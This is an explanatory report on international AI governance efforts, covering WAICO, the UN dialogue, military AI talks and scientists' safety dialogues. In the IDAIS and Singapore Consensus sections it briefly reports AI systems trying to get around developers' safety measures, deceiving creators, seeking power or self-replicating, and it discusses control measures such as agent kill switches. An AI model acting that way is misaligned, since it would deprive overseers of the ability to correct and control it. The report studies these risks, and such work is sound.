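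Of the organization's published functions, work on standards is the closest to safety. A technical standard could set out how to check whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, or what a company must report after an AI system fails. It could also just specify a data format so that a Chinese camera works with a Kazakh traffic system. The published functions cover both kinds of standard, and compatibility standards are easier to agree on.

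Support for open-source AI can both help and harm safety. Researchers in Addis Ababa can examine an open model without asking its developer's permission. But users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it if it turns out to help people build cyberweapons. An organisation that promotes open models should arrange tests before their release, but nothing published so far suggests that WAICO will.

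### At least two ratifications

Many accounts date WAICO's creation from July, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) announced it as an accomplished fact, but this was legally premature. A country that signs a treaty of this kind shows that it intends to join. Its duties under the treaty usually begin only after it and enough other countries have ratified or accepted the treaty under their own laws.

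China was the first to ratify the agreement. The standing committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the agreement less than two weeks later. Kazakov (2026) reports in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that the decree requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. China is therefore probably the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and counts the ratifications.

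By early December 2026, at least two of the 38 founding members had completed their own approval. Others may have done so without international press coverage. On 9 November, Guo spoke of "preparing" the organisation and promised to get it running as an actual body, which suggests that there was still a lot to do.

He also said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. He did not mention safety in these remarks, although he had told reporters in September that measures against loss of control needed timely improvement. The ministry evidently treats safety as a separate subject.

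### The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Ten days before the Shanghai signing, the United Nations opened its own forum for all countries, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had set it up by a resolution in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel reviews existing research on the risks and benefits of AI but does not test models itself. It reports to the Dialogue every year.

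| | WAICO | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Countries that join; 38 founding members by November 2026 | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society groups |
| Legal basis | An international agreement | A General Assembly resolution |
| Mandate | Cooperation and governance, including standards, compatible systems and open-source AI | Discussing cooperation and sharing experience of AI governance |
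| How it works | Planned permanent body in Shanghai | A yearly meeting of up to two days |
| Output | The founding agreement; no standards or programmes yet known | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Known power to bind governments on AI safety | None | None |

Safe and trustworthy AI is one of the Dialogue's official subjects, along with capacity building, human rights and the compatibility of national rules. The resolution limits the Dialogue to civilian uses of AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write the summary. Governments do not negotiate a joint text, so they can talk more freely, but none of them has to accept the result.

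The UN has the wider membership. Every WAICO member can attend its Dialogue, while roughly 155 UN members are outside WAICO. But the Dialogue lasts two days, and if all 193 governments shared six hours of speaking time a day, each would have less than four minutes in total. Togo or Dominica could get more practical help from a permanent office that answers questions and organises courses, if WAICO opens one.

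The two bodies do not have to compete. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing in Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative Xi launched in 2023. China presents this as support. In the same speech, however, Guterres said "every nation needs a seat at the table", and the UN's membership comes closer to that than WAICO's does.

WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not part of the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape the governance of technology "outside the United Nations system". WAICO does not have to report to the General Assembly, and non-member countries have no say in its programme.

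### Do other forums leave most countries out?

China's main argument for WAICO is that existing forums exclude most of the world. Xi called its founding an answer to "the call of the Global South". The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily argued in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) that developing countries were seriously under-represented in AI governance, while the technology advanced rapidly and the rules remained fragmented.

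The best evidence for this comes from the UN rather than China. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the secretary-general's advisory body on AI counted which countries took part in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, most of them developing countries, took part in none. Forums on frontier risks are narrower still. Kenya was the only African founder of the network of AI safety institutes, and Sierra Leone was the only African country on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris declaration.

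China's complaint was therefore well founded in 2024 but is weaker now. The advisory body left out both regional organisations, such as ASEAN, and the UN itself, which now has a forum open to every country. WAICO's larger members also had other places to speak, since Brazil, Indonesia and Russia all belong to the G20, which adopted AI principles in 2019. The complaint applies better to Laos, Togo and Dominica.

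It is also uncertain how much say these smaller countries will have in WAICO. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations came to the Shanghai conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but their attendance does not show that they will help decide what WAICO does. So far, China has proposed WAICO, hosted the signing, ratified first and set out the organisation's priorities. The voting rules and the nationality of WAICO's senior staff will show whether other members can change those priorities.

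### Chinese standards and exports

The opposite view is that WAICO will mainly help Chinese companies sell AI. The functions the RCC lists make this plausible. A supplier gains a lot when foreign customers adopt the technical standards it already follows, because competitors may have to make many changes to their products while it makes none. Chinese companies also lead in open models, so an organisation that promotes open-source AI will often be promoting theirs. The countries signed the agreement on the eve of a conference that produced major business deals.

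Training could have a similar effect. The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places in AI over five years, or about 1,000 a year, which is fewer than ten a year for each country. It is unclear whether WAICO will run the courses. An engineer from Cameroon who learns on Huawei chips and DeepSeek models will probably find it easiest to keep using them at home, but much of what the engineer learns will also apply to any other supplier's products.

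WAICO's standards could also affect countries outside it. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments that regulate a product should normally use international standards as the basis where suitable ones exist. If WAICO's standards came to count as international standards, non-members could come under pressure to follow them. This is a distant prospect because the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission already write international AI standards, with China taking part, and other countries would probably object to a rival in which they had no vote.

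None of the known provisions requires members to buy Chinese technology or adopt a particular Chinese standard. Common standards can weaken a dominant supplier, because a ministry whose systems follow them can replace a Chinese model with an Indian or Brazilian one. The strength of the charge that WAICO serves Chinese exports depends mainly on who writes the standards. The charge will be hard to sustain if WAICO adopts existing international standards and helps its members apply them, but much stronger if Chinese committees write the first drafts and the other members only approve them.

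This work could cause trouble sooner for ASEAN. At least four of its members could soon be discussing technical standards in Shanghai without the others, while ASEAN's own working group tries to harmonise policy. Those members could keep ASEAN informed and start from its guides, but they have no known duty to do so.

WAICO's membership also limits what it can do about frontier models. Its members include Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, which are or have recently been under extensive American sanctions, so American developers would be very unlikely to give it access to their unreleased models. Chinese developers don't face this obstacle, and China could ask them to let specialists from several member countries test their most capable models before release. This would give WAICO a role in safety that neither the UN Dialogue nor any regional forum has. China has not announced any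 plan to do this.

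## Talks on military AI

The UN's new dialogue on AI and ASEAN's AI guide both exclude military uses, which governments discuss separately in meetings of defence ministers and arms-control diplomats. Governments have sometimes written about loss of control more openly in those meetings than in ASEAN's civilian statements with outside powers. Groups of states in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The largest military powers have accepted little of this. In November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for these weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

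An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Military AI is a much wider category, and armed forces also use it to sort satellite images, plan supplies and suggest targets to officers. A system that mistakes a fishing boat in the South China Sea for a naval vessel could start a crisis even if a human gives every order to fire.

### What ASEAN's defence ministers agreed

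ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. In the text published by ASEAN (2025), they note that their armed forces are already adopting AI. They expect AI to make military operations more precise, but they also worry that it could fuel an arms race, lead to miscalculation, leave forces too dependent on it and make it easier for a conflict to start. The ministers made four commitments:

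- promote responsible use, and ensure that accountability "can never be transferred to machines";
- narrow the gaps between members' abilities through training, joint research and technology transfer;
- build shared knowledge of AI, partly through ASEAN's existing bodies for cyber defence;
- encourage the expert groups that ASEAN runs with outside powers to include AI in their work, "where appropriate".

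The first commitment matters most for safety. Under it, if a targeting system picks the wrong building, an officer or a government must answer for the mistake and cannot blame the software. But the ministers did not explain how an investigator would find the person responsible, and knowing whom to blame does not make the system more accurate. They also recognised a need for safeguards, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", but they did so in the preamble, not in the four commitments.

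The other three are mostly about getting better at AI. The ministers did not agree to test military systems together, report failures to one another or rule out any type of weapon. They welcomed ASEAN's guide to civilian AI but did not order a military version.

The clearest follow-up came in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025, when the ministers adopted guidelines and a roadmap for the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network. They had chosen the network as one of the bodies to work on AI, though its main job is to strengthen members' defences against cyberattacks. In their declaration from that meeting (ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting [ADMM], 2025), they welcomed the Penang statement as a way to "enhance collective defence capabilities in AI" but left out its safeguards. American and ASEAN leaders similarly left out the risks when they recalled their own AI statement that month.

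ASEAN's defence research institutes have been somewhat more open about the problems. In a report published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, their network lists concerns about accountability, bias and over-reliance on AI. It also names vulnerability to cyberattacks and differences between members as key challenges.

### No commitment from the outside powers

ASEAN's defence ministers meet eight outside powers every year in a forum called the ADMM-Plus. AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) lists them as Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The forum has seven expert groups, on subjects from military medicine to maritime security. None is for AI, and the closest is the group on cybersecurity.

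The Penang statement was ASEAN's own text, and the outside powers did not sign it. They could have supported it on 1 November 2025, when the ADMM-Plus met in Kuala Lumpur the day after ASEAN's ministers welcomed it. But the *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers’ Meeting Plus* (2025), which all nineteen governments adopted, does not mention AI. The governments described their contributions to the expert groups as "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding".

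The omission of AI may not mean that anyone objected to it. The statement marked the forum's fifteenth anniversary, and much of it is general. But the ministers also included the law of the sea, training and a communications link between defence ministries, so a sentence on AI would have fit.

The next meeting, in Cebu in October 2026, does not seem to have changed much. ASEAN's ministers adopted two documents, one for the 50th anniversary of the region's friendship treaty and one for the 20th anniversary of their own meetings, according to *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026). The second may contain a passage on AI. The Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro Jr., gave the wider forum three priorities: international law, continued practical cooperation, and food and energy security. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed a new US-ASEAN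 defence framework, along with closer naval coordination and better maritime monitoring, according to *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit* (CNA, 2026).

China sent only its defence attaché in Manila, the lowest-ranking representative it had ever sent to the forum. Its defence ministry accused the Philippines of abusing the chair "to put up obstacles to China's participation" (China Military Online, 2026, *The Philippines Abuses Chairmanship to Put up Obstacles to China's Participation*). The Philippines rejected the accusation (Ariffin, 2026, *Philippines rejects China's claim that it imposed 'obstacles' to ASEAN defence meeting*). An attaché has little authority to accept a new commitment on AI, so China's dispute with one ASEAN member made it harder for all eleven members to discuss AI with Beijing.

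The forum already has a communications link that could help, the ASEAN Direct Communications Infrastructure. The link is meant to reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings, and in 2025 the nineteen governments agreed to use it to share information. If an AI-controlled drone strayed towards another country's ship, the drone's owner could use the link to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The governments would only have to agree to use it for such incidents.

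Singapore took over the chair of the defence meetings on 29 October 2026. The current cycle of expert groups ends in 2027, so Singapore's year as chair would be a good time to propose a group on AI or give the cybersecurity group a clear task. AsiaOne reported that Defence Minister Chan Chun Sing said the forum should stay relevant to "emerging challenges", but he is not known to have proposed either step.

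### The REAIM summits and their regional consultations

Governments discuss military AI in more detail at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits, which were held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also attend. States endorse the results individually, so a government does not need its bloc's agreement.

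In 2024, before the Seoul summit, the organisers held regional consultations with local partners in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online session for Europe and North America. Officials, military officers and outside experts took part. Participants from developing countries wanted training and technical help, and worried about armed groups getting hold of the technology. An army with few AI specialists cannot easily check a system it buys abroad, and it may also have to fight insurgents who use cheap AI-guided drones.

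The 2026 outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, addresses both concerns. The governments that endorsed it want to promote capacity building, "including for developing countries", through regional centres of excellence, lists of contact points and technology cooperation (REAIM, 2026). They also call for better protection of military data against tampering, including by terrorist groups. They did not attach any funding to these aims or say where the centres would be.

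On safety, the document is more specific than ASEAN's joint statements with outside powers. It lists loss of control among the risks of military AI. It also warns that AI could advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions "Artificial Superintelligence" as a possibility. Its recommendations include:

- testing each system for the particular uses that its operators have in mind;
- assessing the risks before deployment and again as conditions change;
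- keeping records that allow investigators to reconstruct what happened;
- setting up ways to report incidents and learn from them;
- considering crisis communications between governments to prevent unintended escalation.

Before using a model tested on open-sea images to identify boats in a crowded harbour, a navy that followed this advice would test it on harbour images and record its mistakes. But governments only "invite" one another, and everyone else concerned, to do these things, with no inspections or penalties.

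Waldersee reported for Reuters that about a third of the countries at the summit agreed to the document on the day. Spain's foreign ministry lists 45 endorsers in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), nearly half of them European Union members.

| Group | Endorsed the 2026 text | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | Philippines, Singapore | The other 9 members |
| African Union | Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal | The other 51 members |
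| CELAC | Chile, Ecuador, Panama | The other 30 members |
| Outside powers in the ADMM-Plus | Australia, Japan, South Korea | China, India, New Zealand, Russia, United States |

The United States had endorsed the texts of both earlier REAIM summits and China the first, so the series has lost the support of the two countries that matter most. Both have made statements of their own about human control of military AI, but these don't commit them to any of REAIM's measures.

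Several delegates told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The Dutch defence minister described the wider problem as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government would be safer if all of them accepted limits, but none wants to be the only one that holds back. The dilemma is real, but it explains the American and Chinese refusal less well, because the document contains no limits that would put an army at a disadvantage, and both countries could have endorsed it and changed almost nothing. Their refusal probably had more to do with politics, or with reluctance to accept even voluntary standards that others might later cite against them.

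The consultations may have slightly increased support for the 2026 text. All four host countries, Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya and Chile, endorsed it. This is weak evidence, since the organisers probably chose hosts that were already sympathetic. Most other governments in those regions did not endorse it.

### Three regional calls for a treaty

Other developing countries have gone further than REAIM on autonomous weapons. In February 2023, governments from across Latin America and the Caribbean met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. In September 2023, the Caribbean Community, a bloc of fifteen mostly small island states, adopted a similar declaration in Trinidad and Tobago. Members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted another in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

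The three texts make much the same core proposal, that governments should ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and should set rules for the rest. For example, a treaty could ban a weapon that hunts for human targets by itself but allow a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles, with limits on where and for how long the crew may leave it on.

These regions have good reason to want binding rules. Few of their governments will build the most advanced weapons, but their people could be attacked with them. A voluntary standard gives a small state little protection against a neighbour, drug gang or foreign power that ignores it. A treaty would not stop a gang either, but it could require governments to control exports, making the weapons harder to buy.

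Spain's list of REAIM endorsers does not include the three host countries, Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago and Sierra Leone, or any other member of the Caribbean Community. Some may consider a voluntary text too weak, and others may not have sent anyone to Spain. REAIM's supporters and the countries calling for a treaty overlap less than one might expect, although Ghana and Senegal belong to both ECOWAS and the REAIM group, and the Philippines supports both a treaty and the REAIM text.

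ASEAN has issued no such call as a bloc. The Philippines hosted an Indo-Pacific meeting on autonomous weapons in Manila in December 2023, but the meeting did not lead to a common ASEAN demand. In Penang, the defence ministers mentioned human control over the use of force but did not specify what weapons may or may not do.

### What reached Geneva

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. They decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a text that dozens of smaller countries support.

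The first two regional declarations came just before a November 2023 meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Russia held up the rules of procedure for more than a day, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants a treaty. The campaign called the meeting "bitter and shambolic" and reported that the delay shut civil society groups out of much of the substantive discussion. Governments then gave a group of experts until 2026 to work out possible "elements" of an instrument, but did not ask it to negotiate one.

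Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority can pass a resolution but cannot impose a treaty on a country that does not want one. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against. The resolution led to informal talks in New York in May 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes this spread of the discussion from Geneva to New York as part of a wider growth in talks on AI and security in 2025.

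By August 2026 more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The states outside the convention could speak in Geneva but had no part in decisions there. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. This was an achievement because the governments with the most advanced weapons had also let the report through, though it did not commit any of them to a treaty.

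After a week of talks that ended in the early hours of 21 November, the convention's members gave themselves two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) details the compromise. Opposition from the United States and Russia had weakened the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said the military powers had imposed many obstacles.

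News organisations disagreed about how much the agreement achieved. Geo News emphasised the aim of regulating the weapons by 2028, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that efforts to establish rules had "run aground". The second description is a bit harsh, because in 2023 governments were willing to discuss only the elements of an instrument, and now they have agreed to work on the rules themselves. But for a Caribbean or West African government that wanted urgent treaty negotiations, the result is slow and leaves out the most important part.

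A large group of states argued for the regional demands in Geneva, and a binding treaty is still possible. It is harder to say how much the declarations contributed, because the Red Cross had been asking for a similar mix of bans and limits since 2021, before any of the three regional meetings, and many European governments also wanted rules. The declarations' main effect was probably to bring in small countries that rarely send specialists to Geneva and would otherwise have had no position.

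### Does it help to agree on a position first?

A bloc benefits from settling its position before it meets a major power. Its smaller members can share the work of studying military AI, and an outside power finds it harder to win them over one at a time. The bloc can also write the first draft, whereas in its civilian AI talks ASEAN has mostly responded to drafts from Washington, Beijing or Tokyo.

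The talks on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines show how this can work. States had failed to agree on a ban under the Geneva convention, so supporters negotiated one outside it. African governments had prepared a common position at a conference in South Africa in May 1997. At the final negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, and supporters refused the exceptions that the United States wanted. The treaty was adopted without those exceptions, but the United States, China, Russia and India never joined it.

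ASEAN has had a similar experience with nuclear weapons. Its members signed a treaty in 1995 to keep them out of Southeast Asia, then asked the five recognised nuclear powers to sign a protocol promising to respect it. None had signed by mid-2025. By agreeing among themselves first, ASEAN's members created a rule that bound them but gained little influence over the nuclear powers.

Agreeing first is also of little use if the common position contains no demands. ASEAN's defence ministers had a common text on AI eight months before they met the outside powers in Kuala Lumpur. In it they asked only that AI be raised in the expert groups where appropriate, a request the powers could ignore without consequence. A better request would be small and easy to check, such as a promise to use the existing communications link to report accidents involving AI-controlled ships or aircraft. Any of the eight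 powers could accept that without giving up a weapon, and a refusal would at least be visible.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now have to decide how long to keep negotiating in Geneva, where the major powers take part but any one of them can block the result. If those talks produce only voluntary rules by 2028, supporters could negotiate a separate treaty, as supporters of a landmine ban did. It would bind the governments that joined and might make these weapons less acceptable elsewhere. But it would be much weaker without the countries that build the most advanced systems, and AI-guided drones are easier to make than most weapons that treaties have restricted.

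## Unofficial talks among scientists, think tanks and companies

Scientists who don't speak for any government have agreed on limits for AI that their governments have not accepted. American and Chinese researchers have done much of this work together, often with Singapore's help. Experts from Africa, Latin America and the rest of Southeast Asia have seldom taken part, and have even more rarely helped write the results.

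### The 2025 conference in Singapore

The best-documented example is the Singapore Conference on AI, held on 26 April 2025. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised it with support from the digital ministry, according to the conference's *SCAI 2025*, so the government presumably paid most of the cost. The date helped attendance. Teo (2025) noted in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* that Singapore was also hosting about 8,500 people that week for a large machine-learning conference.

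Many participants were officials, but they contributed as individuals, which makes this a Track 1.5 meeting. The resulting research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), names 113 people, including its planning committee. Roughly 40 worked for American organisations, about 20 for Singaporean ones and 15 for Chinese ones. Most of the others came from Britain, Canada, the rest of Europe, Japan and South Korea.

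The American group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and academics from universities such as MIT, but apparently nobody from the federal government. The Chinese participants came mainly from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. No one represented an Indian or African organisation, or any of the other ten countries that now belong to ASEAN. Latin America had one participant, who worked for a French research institute and its branch in Chile.

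Eight scientists and policy scholars on the planning committee wrote the first draft. Five worked in North America, two at Tsinghua and one in Singapore. They started from the International AI Safety Report, a research review backed by 33 governments, and from earlier research agendas by companies and public institutes. All participants could then comment over several rounds, in writing and at the conference. Five writing coordinators, two of them IMDA officials, worked on the text.

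Nobody voted on or signed the text, and it does not record objections. "Consensus" therefore means that the drafters found broad agreement, and some of the 113 may well disagree with particular items.

### Three areas of research

The first area is risk assessment, which means finding out how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Researchers need better tests, measurements that others can reproduce, and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it.

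The second area, development, covers building a system that people can trust. Developers specify how the system should behave, design it to behave that way, and then verify that it does. Each step can go wrong separately. A clinic's chatbot could follow its specification perfectly and still be dangerous if the specification didn't cover what to do when a patient describes a heart attack.

The third is control, in which operators monitor a system once it is running and step in when it misbehaves. In 2025 this area also included tracking AI systems across society and helping society adapt to them.

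The participants argued that competitors could cooperate on some of this work while giving up little, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share information on aviation safety. Their first example was agreeing on the threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable. An American and a Chinese company could agree, without revealing how they trained their models, that a model should not help someone carry out a cyberattack.

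They left AI policy research out of the agenda. That probably made agreement easier, because a list of useful experiments does not require anyone to delay a product. They also did not have to decide who should pay for the tests or what should happen to a model that fails one.

### The 2026 update

Singapore held a second conference in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, up from 11 the year before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth research area, societal resilience, because the contributors concluded from the growing number of incidents that prevention alone was not enough. They estimated that open models were 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability measured.

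The new area suits countries without frontier developers. A health ministry can plan how its hospitals would work during a cyberattack, or collect reports of AI failures, without OpenAI's permission. The contributors also want safety benchmarks that work across many languages, which Singapore and its partners have begun to test.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under the first, "least privilege", an agent gets only the access it needs for its current task. For example, a ministry that used an agent to sort visa applications would let it read the applications but not the staff payroll, and a person would have to approve any wider access. Another is that people must be able to stop an agent with a switch it cannot disable. The contributors found similar advice on least privilege in guidance from Singapore, China and the United States, which is useful for a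 government that wants to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers.

China gained more influence over the drafting in 2026. Five of the fourteen steering committee members worked in China, and one of the three lead writers came from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. Other developing countries gained much less. The contributors included an official from India's IT ministry, a researcher from the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, and the head of AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works mainly in Southeast Asia. All three could comment, but none was on the steering committee or among the writing coordinators. Singapore's is the only ASEAN government on the list.

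Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, asked the AI community to broaden participation so that smaller countries would not be "passive consumers" of other people's technology (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). A good way to start would be to ask a researcher from Jakarta or Nairobi to write part of the next draft.

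### What officials have done with the Consensus

Officials have mostly used the Consensus as a research agenda and a starting point for further talks. Teo mentioned offers of funding for the projects it recommends but gave no amounts. She also said the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local group, to connect the May discussions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Speakers at a session for policymakers presented the Consensus as an existing international framework alongside the OECD's AI principles, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

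Teo announced a programme to accredit private companies that test AI systems. The programme fits the 2025 call for independent audits, but Singapore had been promoting AI testing for years and might have created it anyway. No government or bloc appears to have formally adopted the Consensus as policy. Its contributors did not ask for adoption, and described the 2026 version as "not a policy document".

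### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller meetings that reach bolder conclusions. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, leading computer scientists from Canada, China and the United States, convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Other institutions, including the Berggruen Institute in Venice and two research institutes in Shanghai, help host the meetings.

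At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they described how governments could enforce these limits. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the lines, and countries could make market access conditional on meeting global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

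In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists discussed evidence that some AI systems already try to get around their developers' safety measures. They called for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the checks. At the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, they warned that people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year, and called on governments to work together to prevent this (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

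These talks come much closer to AI safety in the strict sense than ASEAN's statements with outside powers, but developing countries other than China had almost no part in them. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement, 15 came from Chinese organisations and nearly all the others from North America and Europe, judging by the list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Only two people from Southeast Asia, both working in Singapore, signed any of the first four statements, and no one from Africa, Latin America or South Asia did.

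The organisers can reasonably argue that a dialogue meant to keep frontier models under control needs people from the United States and China, where most of those models are developed. They can also argue that thirty people can draft a statement in three days more easily than three hundred. But global red lines would need support from governments whose experts had no say in choosing them.

A newer working group, set up by the nuclear security organisation NTI and Concordia AI, has the same limited membership. It aims to improve tests of whether AI models have dangerous biological abilities. Its experts will come from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, according to NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks*. Few other countries can run such tests, but a disease outbreak would spread to countries outside the group.

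### AI Safety Asia and the older think tanks

AI Safety Asia, founded in 2024, started with the countries these dialogues leave out. Between September 2024 and March 2025 it held six roundtables with at least one expert on every Southeast Asian country. About half of the 25 speakers on its published list worked in or spoke about ASEAN countries other than Singapore. The speakers included officials from the Philippines, Cambodia and Timor-Leste, and a former Indonesian trade minister. More than 1,000 people took part, most of them as listeners.

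The main product was a report that AI Safety Asia wrote with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank (Chua et al., August 2025). Speakers reviewed the profiles of the countries they had discussed. The three main authors wrote the ten recommendations themselves, and the roundtables did not discuss them directly. Southeast Asian experts therefore had some control over how the report described their countries, but less over its recommendations to their governments.

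Chua and colleagues called frontier and catastrophic risks "a major blind spot" across the region. They recommended that ASEAN agree on a common position on catastrophic risks, having found none in the bloc's AI roadmap. They acknowledged as a weakness of their method that civil society panellists spoke mostly about government policy, perhaps because officials were sitting beside them. Track 1.5 meetings give experts access to officials but may make them less candid.

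AI Safety Asia (AISA) also runs a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*. In a country with few AI specialists, an official who has taken the course may be more useful than another report. AISA's budgets are small. One funding request was for 60,000 US dollars to hold a session at an AI summit and follow it up.

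The table compares the four cases with the best records of attendance. It leaves out China and Singapore when counting participants from developing countries.

| Talks | Organiser | Funding | From other developing countries | Their part in drafting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore conference, 2025 | IMDA | Presumably Singapore's government | 1 of 113, counting Chile | Comments | Research agenda in three areas |
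| Singapore conference, 2026 | IMDA | Presumably Singapore's government | At least 3 of more than 100 | Comments | Updated agenda and guide to AI agents |
| International Dialogue in Shanghai, 2025 | Safe AI Forum and two Shanghai institutes | No corporate AI labs fund the Safe AI Forum | 0 of 32 signatories | None | Statement on deception and red lines |
| AI Safety Asia roundtables, 2024–25 | AI Safety Asia | Not stated in the report | About half of 25 named speakers | Reviewed country profiles | Report with ten recommendations |

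Southeast Asia's older security think tanks have had more influence on governments, though on other subjects. In 1991 the ASEAN-ISIS network proposed that ASEAN use its yearly meetings with outside powers to discuss security. ASEAN's leaders endorsed such discussions the next year, and the ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994, with the United States, China, Russia and others taking part. The think tanks were not solely responsible, since Japan's foreign minister had made a similar proposal in 1991. But they knew the officials personally, and ASEAN could carry out their proposal through meetings it already held.

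Some regional institutes still have access to ministers on AI. One is ERIA, a research institute that works closely with ASEAN. At a ministers' roundtable in Kuala Lumpur in August 2025, its managing director for policy design, Aladdin Rillo, called for more cooperation on AI standards and on moving data across borders (ERIA, 2025).

Most unofficial reports get a less enthusiastic response. After Viet Nam hosted the second ASEAN Future Forum in February 2025, the organisers' report went to the leaders "for notation" and to other ASEAN bodies "for reference", according to ASEAN's *58th AMM Joint Communique* (2025).

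### What AI companies offer and withhold

AI companies attend many of these meetings. All the American developers named earlier sent people to both Singapore conferences. The 2025 attendee list included no major Chinese developer, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group attended in 2026. DeepSeek is on neither list. Staff of Anthropic and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Stepfun have signed statements at the International Dialogues, but no staff of OpenAI, Google or Meta signed any of the first four statements.

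The companies bring practical knowledge that few academics have. Contributors to the guide to agents drew on developers' advice and published documents. OpenAI, for example, runs its Codex coding agents with internet access switched off by default. Anthropic has explained why an agent needs limits on both the files it can change and the networks it can reach, since an attacker could use unrestricted access to either to get around limits on the other. A ministry could require both precautions in its own contracts.

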